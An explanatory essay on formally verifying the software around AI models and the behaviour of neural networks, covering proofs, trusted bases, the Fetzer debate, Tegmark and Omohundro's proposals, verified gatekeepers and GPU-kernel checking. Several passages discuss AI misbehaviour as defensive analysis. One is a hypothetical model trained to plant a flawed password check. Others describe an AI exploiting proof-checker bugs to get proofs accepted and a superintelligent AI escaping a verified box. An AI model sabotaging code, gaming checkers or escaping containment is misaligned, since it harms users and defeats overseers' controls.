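# Verifying the software around AI systems and verifying what neural networks do

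## What a formal proof says about a program

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precisely stated requirement, using a proof that a machine can check. Computer scientists have worked on it since the late 1960s, but for most of that time they applied it to small, critical programs, because the proofs were long and few people could write them. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who had largely left the field for software testing, judges that the leading language models of late 2025 made proofs practical that few teams would have dared to attempt before. People would also like to verify AI systems themselves, which can mean proving things about the software that runs and confines a model or about what a trained network will output. Both kinds of proof rest on the same few ideas, which a very small program can illustrate.

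### A program of three lines

A specification is a requirement written as a formula in a logic. The implementation is the program meant to meet it. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, that ends in the statement that the implementation meets the specification. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects each step. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof to guarantee that the implementation meets the specification, including the checker, the hardware, and the assumptions about how the programming language behaves.

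Suppose a company keeps a list of rules, each of them a pair (user, file), and a user may open a file only if the pair is on the list. This function makes the decision:

```
allowed(rules, user, file):
    if rules is empty:                  return false
    if the first rule is (user, file):  return true
    otherwise:                          return allowed(remaining rules, user, file)
```

Its specification is that, for every list L, user u and file f, allowed(L, u, f) is true if and only if some position in L holds the pair (u, f). The formula doesn't determine how the program searches the list, so a program that sorted the list first could also meet it.

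Testing cannot establish a claim about every list. With a thousand users and a thousand files there are a million possible rules, which make 10^18 lists of three rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that testers can run a program on only a finite part of its possible inputs, so tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. Induction can prove a claim about every list because each list is either empty or consists of one rule in front of a shorter list, and the proof only has to cover those two cases.

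The function returns false for the empty list, which is correct because the list has no positions that could hold the pair.

Suppose the list is a rule r followed by a shorter list R, and assume that the function is right about R. If r is the pair (u, f), the function returns true, which is correct because the pair is at the front of the list. If r is some other pair, the function returns its answer for R. By assumption, that answer is true exactly when R contains (u, f). Since r is not (u, f), the whole list contains (u, f) exactly when R does, so the answer is also correct for the whole list.

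The function is therefore correct for the empty list, hence for every list of one rule, hence for every list of two, and so on, which means that half a page of proof covers infinitely many inputs.

If a programmer changed the function to stop after 1,000 rules and return false, tests with short lists would all still pass, but the proof would fail. When the pair is last in a list of 1,001 rules, the function returns false for the whole list but true for the 1,000 rules after the first, so the step from R to the longer list no longer holds. A proof rules out such mismatches between the specification and the implementation.

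The proof also leaves a gap between the specification and the world. Suppose the list still contains (Dana, payroll), although Dana left the company in March. The function lets her in, as the specification requires, and the theorem is still true. Adding a requirement that no former employee gets access would make the specification depend on a list of former employees, which the personnel office might not keep up to date. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the best-known correctness proofs, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The newsletter Computer Things gives a cruder example, a function named `inc` that subtracts one from its input. It is provably correct if the specification requires only that the function take an integer and return an integer.

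### Three families of tool

Proofs about real programs are checked by computer. A person (or now an AI) works out the argument and enters it into a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, using commands called tactics. Tactics can be large and complicated software, but each has to produce a complete proof object, which a small core program then checks. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. According to Rocq's documentation, the design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which is to keep the part that needs trust small and separate. The same design lets people use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI. Writing the proofs takes a lot of work: Donaldson cites about 165,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C code.

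Dafny, and Verus for Rust programs, automate more of the work. The programmer annotates the code with what must be true before and after each function runs, and gives each loop an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. If `allowed` were a loop, its invariant would be that none of the rules examined so far is the pair in question. The tool turns the annotated code into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. This is quick when it works, but solvers rely on rules of thumb, and Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering two statements can break a proof that previously succeeded. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, reported that this brittleness grew with their code until it delayed releases.

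Model checkers require the least work from the user, who describes a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, then states a property such as "no two clients ever hold the lock at once". The tool searches the reachable states. If the property fails, it prints the sequence of moves that leads to the failure, which is often more useful to an engineer than a proof. However, the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. For example, a plain search could try `allowed` on every list of up to four rules and would catch most mistakes, but it would miss code that stops after 1,000 rules.

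### What has to be taken on trust

According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean without human help, got it to pass the test suite and proved it correct. One theorem states that for any data, any compression level and any output limit at least as large as the data, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. This specification is useful, but it does not require the compressed data to be any smaller, so two functions that merely copied their input would satisfy a theorem of the same form. It also covers only data that this compressor has produced, not files from other sources.

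*Who watches the watchers*, a blog post of April 2026, reports an attempt to break a verified zlib in Lean by feeding it huge numbers of malformed files. The outcome was mostly a success for verification. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a link post on the experiment, quotes 105 million runs without a memory error in the application code. But there were two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. *Who watches the watchers* describes one in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every compiled Lean program, which was part of the trusted base. A crafted 156-byte file with an extremely large number in its size field made the runtime set aside 23 bytes of memory and then read in far more than fit. The other bug was in the program's own archive parser, which no theorem covered and which passed the size field along without checking it.

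The compiler must also be trusted when someone applies a theorem about a Lean program to the compiled version, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out. In *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's developers list everything their proofs take on trust: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory directly. On some processors the compiler need not be trusted, because an automatic tool verifies its output. The confidentiality proof also assumes that information leaks only through channels in the model, which the developers know is false.

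The checker itself is a smaller worry, but bugs have been found in it. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that let a malicious program make Lean's core checker accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean (2026) fixed it on July 22. Six days later Lean (2026) fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even under the procedure Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

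Someone honestly trying to prove a theorem is very unlikely to stumble on such a hole, but an AI under pressure to produce accepted proofs might find one. Lean's manual places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. The sensible defense is to run proofs through several checkers written by different people. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself, which is 20 to 50 percent slower than the original but can check all of Lean's mathematical library, and proved parts of the checking procedure correct. Checkers can't catch a wrong specification, because they establish only that a theorem has a valid proof, so a person still has to read the theorem to see whether it states the intended property.

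### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not, even in principle, deliver what its founders had promised. He reasoned that a proof concerns abstract objects, while a running program is a process in a physical machine, and people know about physical machines only from experience, never with certainty. He concluded that one can prove things about an algorithm but not about what a physical computer will do. His main target was C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that one can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by purely deductive reasoning.

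Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) responded furiously to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter with ten signatories. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said it attacked a straw man, since researchers had carefully stated the limits of their proofs in many papers. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare's own account. But as the mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out, Hoare had qualified his sentence with the words "in any given environment", and much of the dispute is about that phrase.

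The reply that has held up best is that verification is applied mathematics. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise compared it with every other use of mathematics on the physical world, where one proves a theorem about a model and has separate, empirical grounds for believing that the model fits. For computers the fit is unusually good, because people designed them and know how they work. Fetzer is right that a proof gives certainty only about the model, and seL4's developers acknowledge this limit when they note that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. The limit is a reason to publish the assumptions but hardly a reason to give up on proofs, since tests don't protect against cosmic rays either.

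Barwise worried more about situations and uses that the designers did not foresee, which he observed cause many failures. He called modeling a computer "a piece of cake" compared with modeling a user's beliefs and desires. Dana's entry on the access list is a failure of this kind, and the risk grows as a specification has to describe more of the human world.

### Neural networks: short code, learned numbers

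A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another, computed in stages called layers. In the simplest design, a layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, adds a list of numbers b, and applies a function such as ReLU to each result. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. The entries of W and b are the network's weights.

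Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and its output is h₁ + h₂. At most one of the two terms is above zero, and the sum is the distance between the inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Now change one weight, so that the output is h₁ − h₂. The network computes x₁ − x₂, a different function, and not a line of the code has changed.

A person chose the weights in this example, but in a real network training sets them. The weights begin as random numbers. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. A large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, has billions of weights or more, while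 a plain program to run one can take as little as a few hundred lines. People wrote those lines and can read them, but almost everything of interest about the model's behavior depends on weights that nobody wrote.

The access function is also divided into code and data. The proof above covers the code and holds for any list. But someone who suspects the list is wrong can read it and delete Dana's entry. No single weight in a language model has a meaning like that, so there is no equivalent entry to delete.

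In use, a model also sits inside a good deal of ordinary software:

- GPU kernels, small programs that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor, do the arithmetic of the layers.
- A compiler translates those programs into the processor's own instructions.
- Serving code receives users' requests, groups them so that the hardware stays busy, runs the model and returns the outputs.
- An operating system and its drivers share out memory and devices among all of this.
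- Isolation software, such as virtual machines and sandboxes, keeps customers apart and confines programs that the model writes or runs.
- Access control determines who may read the weights and which files or tools the model may use.

A fault in any of these can matter even when the model behaves well. Donaldson's example is a failure of isolation between customers whose queries share one graphics processor.

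The word "kernel" has three unrelated meanings in this field. The kernel of an operating system, such as seL4, is its innermost part, which controls the hardware for every other program. A GPU kernel is one of the small arithmetic programs just described. The kernel of a proof assistant is the core that checks finished proofs. The soundness bugs of July 2026 were in Lean's kernel.

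## Two kinds of guarantee, and the argument that treats them as one

A theorem about a running model can hold whatever the model's weights are, or it can hold for one particular set of them.

An infrastructure guarantee has the form "for all weights W of the right shape and all inputs x, the system does P". The right shape means only that the weights are in tables of the sizes the code expects. P might be that the serving code returns each answer only to the customer who asked for it, or that a GPU kernel computes the sums its specification requires.

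A behavior guarantee has the form "for these weights W\*, and all inputs x in a stated set, the output satisfies Q". For example, a network steering a robot might be required never to output "forward" when the sensors report a wall within half a meter. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes the usual way to check such a guarantee with an automatic solver. The user specifies a condition on the inputs (a wall is close) and the opposite of the desired behavior (the output is "forward"), and the solver looks for an input that meets both. If it proves that none exists, the network behaves correctly on the whole set.

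The small network from the previous section can illustrate both guarantees. Its output is a·h₁ + b·h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two ReLU results of its first layer and a = b = 1. One could prove that the program running the network computes this sum correctly for any a and b, which is an infrastructure guarantee. One could also prove a behavior guarantee, that the network's output is never negative, because both weights are positive and ReLU never returns a negative number. If b is changed to −1, the output becomes x₁ − x₂. The infrastructure guarantee still holds, since it covers any a and b, but the behavior guarantee no longer does, because the inputs 0 and 1 give −1.

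A simple test of any claim to have verified an AI system is to imagine replacing the weights with arbitrary others of the same shape. An infrastructure guarantee would still hold without any new work, but a behavior guarantee would need a new proof, which may not exist.

### One server, two models

An infrastructure guarantee holds for all weights, including those of a model that someone trained to do harm, so nobody can use it to tell whether that model or a good one is running. Any theorem that distinguishes the two must be false for the harmful model, so its proof has to rely on a fact about the good model's weights.

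Suppose a company offers a coding assistant from a server whose software it has fully verified. It has proved that no customer can read another's data, that the weights cannot leave the machine over the network, that the log records every request, and that each customer receives exactly the text the model produced. The company owns two models of the same shape. One is helpful, and the other was trained to slip flaws into the code it writes.

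A customer asks for a function that checks passwords. The helpful model writes one that compares the whole password, while the other model writes one that compares only the first eight characters, so anyone who knows those can log in. The server sends the flawed function unchanged to the right customer and logs the request, and all four theorems hold, including the one about exact delivery.

The theorems are still worth having because they show that the sabotaging model cannot read other customers' data or leave its requests out of the log, and that a thief cannot copy the helpful model's weights over the network. If the company also verified the code that decides which weights to load, an outsider could not secretly swap one model for the other. But the flawed function reaches the customer through the server's answers, the one channel the server has to keep open, so more theorems about isolation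 or logging would not block it.

### Networks that never overflow

One kind of theorem depends on the weights but does not show whether the model's answers are good. To save time and energy, some networks compute with small whole numbers. The processor multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results in an accumulator, a store with a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit accumulator holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, and in the usual representation, adding one to the largest value gives the smallest. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) points out that this overflow can flip a value's sign and corrupt what the network computes from it.

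Whether it can happen depends on the size of the weights. For an output with weights w₁ to wₙ and inputs between 0 and 255,

|w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) × 255.

If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 128, the sum can't exceed 32,640, so it always fits. The bound also covers every partial sum, because leaving out terms only makes the right-hand side smaller. Colbert and colleagues built such a condition into training in *A2Q* (2023). Their method caps the total of the absolute weights separately for each output, since each has its own accumulator. According to *A2Q+* (2024), the method also rounds weights toward zero, so that rounding can't push the total over the cap.

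The theorem "this network never overflows" has the form of a behavior guarantee because it fails the replacement test. With weights of 100 and 50, two inputs of 255 give 38,250, which overflows. But the theorem doesn't determine which decisions the network makes. Suppose a network approves a loan when its final sum is positive, and someone flips the sign of every weight in that sum. The network now rejects the people it used to approve, but the proof still works because the weights' absolute values haven't changed.

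It makes more sense to move the condition on the weights into the theorem, which then guarantees that no sum overflows for any inputs in range and any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 128 for each output. This is an infrastructure guarantee with an entry check, which the loading code can do by adding up the absolute values of the weights for each output. Both the helpful and the sabotaging model could pass this check. To bear on whether a model's answers are good, a theorem must depend on the weights, and Q must also describe something about the answers that people care about. Anyone who reads that a neural network has been "formally verified" therefore needs to know what Q was.

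### The argument from cheap proofs

The case for expecting provably safe AI soon goes roughly like this:

1. AI is becoming able to write machine-checked proofs cheaply.
2. Such a proof holds against every adversary that its model covers, however clever.
3. AI systems are software.
4. So people will soon be able to prove AI systems safe.

Few people state the argument this bluntly, but its first two steps have serious support. In December 2025 Willison (2025) relayed a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents have put formal methods within practical reach, and that people can now check the short, readable statement of a result while a machine checks the long proof. The best-known statement about adversaries is in *Provably safe systems*, where the physicist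 Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Their claim is correct as long as the trusted base holds.

The argument shifts between two meanings of "software". The evidence that proofs are easy to produce comes from code that someone wrote to do a definite job. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves explain well why such code is provable: a competent programmer always has an argument for why the code is correct, and divides a large program into parts with an argument for each. A formal proof makes those arguments rigorous. In the access function, for example, the proof has the same two cases that the programmer had to think about.

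In the third step, "software" has to include the weights. Training sets them without anyone having an argument for why they are right, so even an AI that is excellent at turning a programmer's reasoning into a proof has no such reasoning to start from.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that neural networks, like programs, follow a precise sequence of instructions, so formal verification applies to them in principle. But when researchers write a network as ordinary code and check it with tools made for such code, the results are mixed. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), these tools do not scale well to large networks. In response, practitioners have either treated the computer's arithmetic as infinitely precise, which makes the proof unsound for the real program, or gone back to testing.

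If "software" means the code around the model throughout, the argument works, and its conclusion is that people will soon be able to prove many more guarantees about infrastructure, which would be a considerable achievement. If it means the weights throughout, the first step becomes the claim that AI is becoming able to prove facts about billions of learned numbers with little effort. Success with compression libraries is weak evidence for that. Someone would also have to write "safe" as a formula Q, and being better at proving formulas doesn't provide one.

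Official documents often leave open which kind of guarantee they mean. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), prepared for an August 2026 workshop, states that formal methods can potentially provide "guaranteed boundaries on AI systems". This could mean containing the system, which is an infrastructure guarantee, or limiting what the model will output. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, begins with guarantees that AI systems and their supporting infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". But it mentions infrastructure components when it discusses what AI coding agents might make practical.

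### What Tegmark and Omohundro propose

Tegmark and Omohundro don't confuse the two meanings. They want powerful AI systems to consist of proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and to run on hardware that runs only such code. They expect that this code "will generally not be neural networks", whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Networks would be used to discover useful algorithms, which AI tools would then rewrite as ordinary, provable programs. So their plan removes the weights from the deployed system instead of proving things about them.

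Critics of verification often cite the halting problem, the result that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Omohundro answers that we need to verify only programs designed to be verifiable. He is right, and this answers many easy objections, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can design a verifiable system that does what today's language models do.

They also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they reason, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. This shows at most that a proof exists, not that it is short enough to write down. A language model that reads 1,000 pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^4699 possible inputs. A proof that goes through them one by one is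 finite but too long for any computer to store. Whether there is a short proof depends on whether the weights have some structure that a proof could exploit, and Gödel's theorem doesn't settle that.

### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's replies

The most detailed criticism of these proposals, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), instead draws the line between symbols and the physical world. It uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to establish that the lander's software would not fail through bugs of its own, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the total risk of failure to programming faults. By that estimate, perfect software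 would still have left about 80 percent of the risk.

He argues that the threats people worry about most are harder still. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require detailed measurements of a human body and a simulation of the sequence's effect on it over years, but in 2022 simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of the science. And a customer who receives a proof that a chatbot is safe has no easy way of knowing that the proof applies to the chatbot they are using.

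Dickson's examples show the same gap between a proof and a physical machine that Fetzer described, and they show it better than Fetzer's did. The gap doesn't rule out guarantees about a network's behavior, because a trained network is a symbolic object whose weights are known exactly, whereas nobody knows a virus that precisely. Dickson's examples count against the further step from "the output satisfies Q" to "nobody gets hurt". His remarks on AI assistance come closer to the weak point in the hopeful argument. He accepts that AI will probably help with proving theorems, but the hardest work comes earlier, in modeling the world and writing the specification, and he saw little sign of a breakthrough there. He still wants engineers to keep verifying the code of AI systems that may run power plants and water treatment works.

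In the discussion that followed, Omohundro replied that critics had the claim backwards. He and Tegmark were arguing that if a system guarantees a property, there is a proof of it, and that making the proof explicit has great benefits. They were not promising that formal methods could secure any desired property. On DNA, he said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the theorem would be that the synthesis machine makes only sequences on the list, so the proof would not have to determine which sequences are harmful.

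This guarantee has the same form as the one for the access function, with sequences in place of users and files. It could realistically be proved, though the board would still have to judge whether the list is right. It is also more modest than the claim in the 2023 paper, which described hypothetical design systems that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans", so Dickson did not invent the stronger claim.

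The argument about bridges was harder to settle. Omohundro pointed out that engineers have precise rules for building bridges that stay up for centuries, and that a proof assistant could certify that a design follows them. A critic answered that those rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and collapses anyway, and a powerful, hostile AI would be very good at that search. The critic's argument seems better to me wherever the rules are incomplete, as rules about the physical world usually are. It is much weaker against a specification like "only sequences on the list", which leaves little room for interpretation.

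Omohundro has written that effective verification techniques exist for software, operating systems and chips, but that verification is harder at the AI level. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he liked formal verification but had seen many papers substantially over-claim. In reply, Omohundro agreed that methods for proving things about small networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the design behind current language models. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the model and the world. The gatekeeper would let an output through only if the model supplied a proof that the output met a specification.

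A theorem about such a gatekeeper holds for all weights, including the sabotaging model's. On the company's server, a gatekeeper could require a proof that the password function accepts only the complete, correct password, and it would reject the eight-character version. The company still couldn't tell which model it was running, but it wouldn't need to for this request. If the customer asked which of two suppliers to trust, however, there would be no specification to check the answer against.

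### Proofs for the infrastructure only

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, accepts the distinction and considers verifying the learned component a nonstarter. The main reason is a 2024 attempt to write compact proofs about very small transformers. The resources those proofs required grew so fast with model size that Dougherty counts the attempt as approximately a negative result. Dougherty instead favors verifying the ordinary software that everything else depends on, such as SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines, and building verified barriers around AI systems.

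Dougherty also expects less of a finished proof than Omohundro does. Even a perfectly verified component can leak information through side channels, such as timing, that the proof doesn't model, and its specification can be wrong about the world. So Dougherty treats formal verification as one layer of defense among several, while Omohundro, by Dougherty's account, would rather try to close the gap between specification and world. Dougherty thinks a sufficiently superintelligent AI could probably escape even from a verified box, but is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, so the box would be useful for a time.

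Public money has moved in a similar direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 partly to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that timely international agreement on this has become less likely and that AI has progressed faster than expected. The program moved £18 million from its budget for fine-tuning models to tools that let AI agents produce verified software and hardware, with cybersecurity as the first application. The plan still includes proofs about neural networks that control physical systems such as a power grid.

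## Proofs about compilers, GPU kernels and serving code

The most basic guarantee about an AI system's infrastructure is that users receive the output that the network's definition prescribes. Nobody appears to have proved this for a production system, but researchers have proved parts of it, usually for one program at a time. The most important programs are the compiler, the GPU kernels and the serving code.

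### Compilers

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq, is the standard example of a verified compiler. They proved that whenever CompCert translates a C program without reporting an error, the machine code behaves only in ways that the C program allows.

The word "allows" is there because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, C doesn't determine which function runs first in the expression f() + g(). If f prints "f" and g prints "g", a correct compiler can produce code that prints either "fg" or "gf". Computer scientists call a detailed program a refinement of a simpler description if the description allows every behavior of the program. The theorem guarantees nothing about what happens after a program divides by zero or writes past the end of an array, because the C standard places no requirement on it.

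CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which brings it closer to machine code. For each pass, a proof matches the program's executions before and after translation and shows that the new version refines the old one. Refinement is transitive, so the final version refines the original program, and the proofs of the passes combine into a proof of the whole compiler. Donaldson puts CompCert at about 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler itself, about 4,000 define the languages, and the other 32,000 are proof.

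Random testing has provided good evidence that this work is worthwhile. A tool called Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If they disagree, at least one compiler is wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes three years of such testing, in which Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They also found a few bugs in CompCert, in parts the proof didn't cover. Some were in its front end, which was unverified at the time. Another arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert emitted instructions that the processor doesn't have. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith couldn't find wrong-code errors,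 despite about six years of processor time spent on the search.

CompCert targets ordinary processors, while large networks run on GPUs and other specialized chips with compilers of their own. Amazon is building a toolchain in Lean for one such chip, Trainium, which Anthropic and other AI companies use. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean in four components:

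- an assembler, which turns readable instructions into the chip's binary format
- a semantics, which defines what each instruction does to the state of the chip
- a simulator and debugger, which runs Trainium programs according to that semantics
- a chain of compilation steps from structured programs down to instructions, which was "very short right now".

The goal is a proof like CompCert's for each step in the chain. In the April 2026 talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), called the compiler Waimea and still listed a proof from source program to machine code as a long-term goal. So although the 200,000 lines are nearly five times the length of CompCert, they mainly describe the machine and provide tools for working with it, rather than prove the compiler correct.

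Each generation of the chip has several hundred instructions, and according to de Moura their specification changes several times a week. The team therefore generates the Lean definitions automatically from the hardware designers' source. This keeps the model up to date, but any mistake in the source would also enter the model, and a proof based on the model couldn't reveal it.

### Races between threads

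A verified compiler carries the mistakes in a program over into the machine code. On a GPU, a common mistake is the data race, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and no synchronization determines which goes first.

Suppose thread t replaces a[t] in a shared array with a[t] + a[t+1], and the array holds a[4] = 1, a[5] = 2 and a[6] = 3. Thread 4 should write 1 + 2 = 3. But if thread 5 finishes before thread 4 reads a[5], then a[5] is already 5, and thread 4 writes 6. The usual fix is a barrier, a point that no thread passes until all of them have reached it. Every thread reads its two numbers, waits at the barrier, and then writes.

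Thousands of threads can run in too many orders for a tool to prove the repaired kernel correct by checking each one. GPUVerify, which Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research started in 2011, simplifies the problem in two ways. First, if barriers are the only form of synchronization, a kernel without races gives the same result in any order, so the tool can analyze a single order as long as it also checks for races. Second, a race is always between two threads, so the tool can analyze two arbitrary distinct threads, i and j, and assume that the others may have written anything to shared memory.

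In the repaired kernel, both threads only read before the barrier. After the barrier, one writes a[i] and the other writes a[j], which are different locations because i ≠ j. This argument covers any number of threads. In the original kernel, the same analysis finds the race at j = i + 1. GPUVerify automates the argument. It rewrites the kernel as a sequential program for two threads, adds code that logs and compares their memory accesses, and passes the result to a solver like those Dafny uses.

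GPUVerify handled most kernels in the public benchmark collections and found real races. Its limits were false alarms and running times that could change dramatically with the choice of solver, rather than the size of the kernels. Loops need invariants, so the tool guessed many candidates and threw out those it couldn't prove. When the remaining ones weren't enough, the user saw a warning that looked just like one for a real bug. The assumption about the other threads also caused false alarms. In some kernels, each thread reads from shared memory the location it should write to. Because the tool assumes that this memory could hold anything, it has to allow for two threads writing to the same location.

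Audiences often asked Donaldson whether they could trust the GPU compiler. His student Christopher Lidbury adapted Csmith to OpenCL, a language for GPU programs, and the resulting tool found more than 50 compiler bugs, most of them in commercial products. A proof that a kernel has no races doesn't protect against any of these bugs.

### Kernels on current chips

Newer hardware undermined GPUVerify's first shortcut. Recent NVIDIA chips have units that copy data and multiply matrices in the background while the threads keep running. In a typical fast kernel, one group of 32 threads fetches the next block of numbers while another group uses the matrix unit to multiply the current block. The groups coordinate through a barrier with two counters, one for the threads and operations that haven't yet signaled the barrier and one for the bytes still being copied. The barrier opens and resets when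 both counters reach zero. But the byte counter rises when a thread registers a copy and falls when the copy finishes, so both counters can reach zero too soon in a badly ordered kernel. Later updates then count toward the wrong round.

Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) present a tool for such kernels in *SentryWard*. It follows one execution, notes which round each update and each wait belongs to, and tries to prove that they belong to the same rounds in every other execution. If it succeeds, one diagram of which events must precede which is valid for all executions, and the tool uses it to look for races. A kernel with no races computes a fixed formula from its inputs. The tool derives this formula and compares it with the formula for a simple reference program. Such comparisons are also recent. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues describe their tool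 as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. They applied it to kernels that people, compilers and language models had optimized.

Wu and colleagues took 189 kernels, each with fixed table sizes, from 12 widely used libraries and compilers. SentryWard verified 105 of them, typically in about 15 seconds, and flagged possible errors in 64. It couldn't settle the other 20, mostly because the path through the program depended on the data. The developers of four libraries, including vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, confirmed and fixed errors.

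One of these was in FlashMLA, where a thread could overwrite a number before its partner had read it. The kernel had passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the researchers added a small delay before the partner's read, 637 of the tests gave wrong outputs. After they added the missing barrier, all 1,534 passed even with the delay. The 64 flagged kernels contain fewer than 64 distinct faults that cause wrong answers, because ten of them are variants of one program with the same fault, and in one case the machine code was already right because the current compiler happens to insert the missing wait.

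SentryWard's verdicts apply only to the table sizes it was given. Proofs written in a proof assistant can cover all sizes, but they take much more work. In *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), Koska, Koska and Koska defined in Lean what programs in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, can do, and proved nine small programs correct with help from several language models. The programs total 454 instructions and the proofs total 34,034 lines, or about 75 lines per instruction. Half of those lines are for a single 98-instruction matrix multiplication that uses the background copy units.

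Their proof for FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, shows how a fast program can differ from its specification. Attention is the operation by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens, the pieces of text it reads. Each earlier token i has a score sᵢ and a list of numbers vᵢ, and the result is an average weighted by the exponentials of the scores:

(exp(s₁)·v₁ + … + exp(sₙ)·vₙ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

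Exponentials of large scores overflow, so programs first subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves the result unchanged. FlashAttention processes the tokens before it knows the largest score, so it stores the largest so far, m, and the numerator and denominator computed with m. When it finds a larger score m′, it multiplies both by exp(m − m′) and continues with m′. The invariant is that after each token, the stored numerator and denominator are correct for the tokens read so far. Changing m preserves the invariant because exp(sᵢ − m) · exp(m − m′) = exp(sᵢ − m′).

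Koska and colleagues proved that every completed execution of their programs gives the right answer. This would be trivially true if a mistake in the model ruled out all executions, so they took the unusual precaution of also proving, for each program, that at least one completed execution exists. The theorems still depend on the compiler below PTX and the hardware being correct, and they don't establish that a program always finishes. The researchers wrote the nine programs by hand to keep them simple, and compiler output would be harder to verify. They also treated the chip's numbers as exact real numbers, as Wu and colleagues did.

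### A clean specification for serving code

Large programs rarely have a short specification, but Donaldson points out that serving a language model is an exception. The model uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the server draws one at random. The next token is therefore a mathematical function of the weights, the tokens so far and the random numbers used in the draw. The whole specification could be a slow program that recomputes everything for each new token.

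Real servers avoid most of that work by using a cache. In each layer of the network, every token has a key, which determines its score for later tokens, and a value, the vᵢ in the formula above. In the usual design, tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so a token's key and value never change once computed, and the server stores them in the cache. The server's output then depends on each token's entry being what the slow program would compute from the same weights and the same text up to that token. Three common optimizations make this harder to guarantee.

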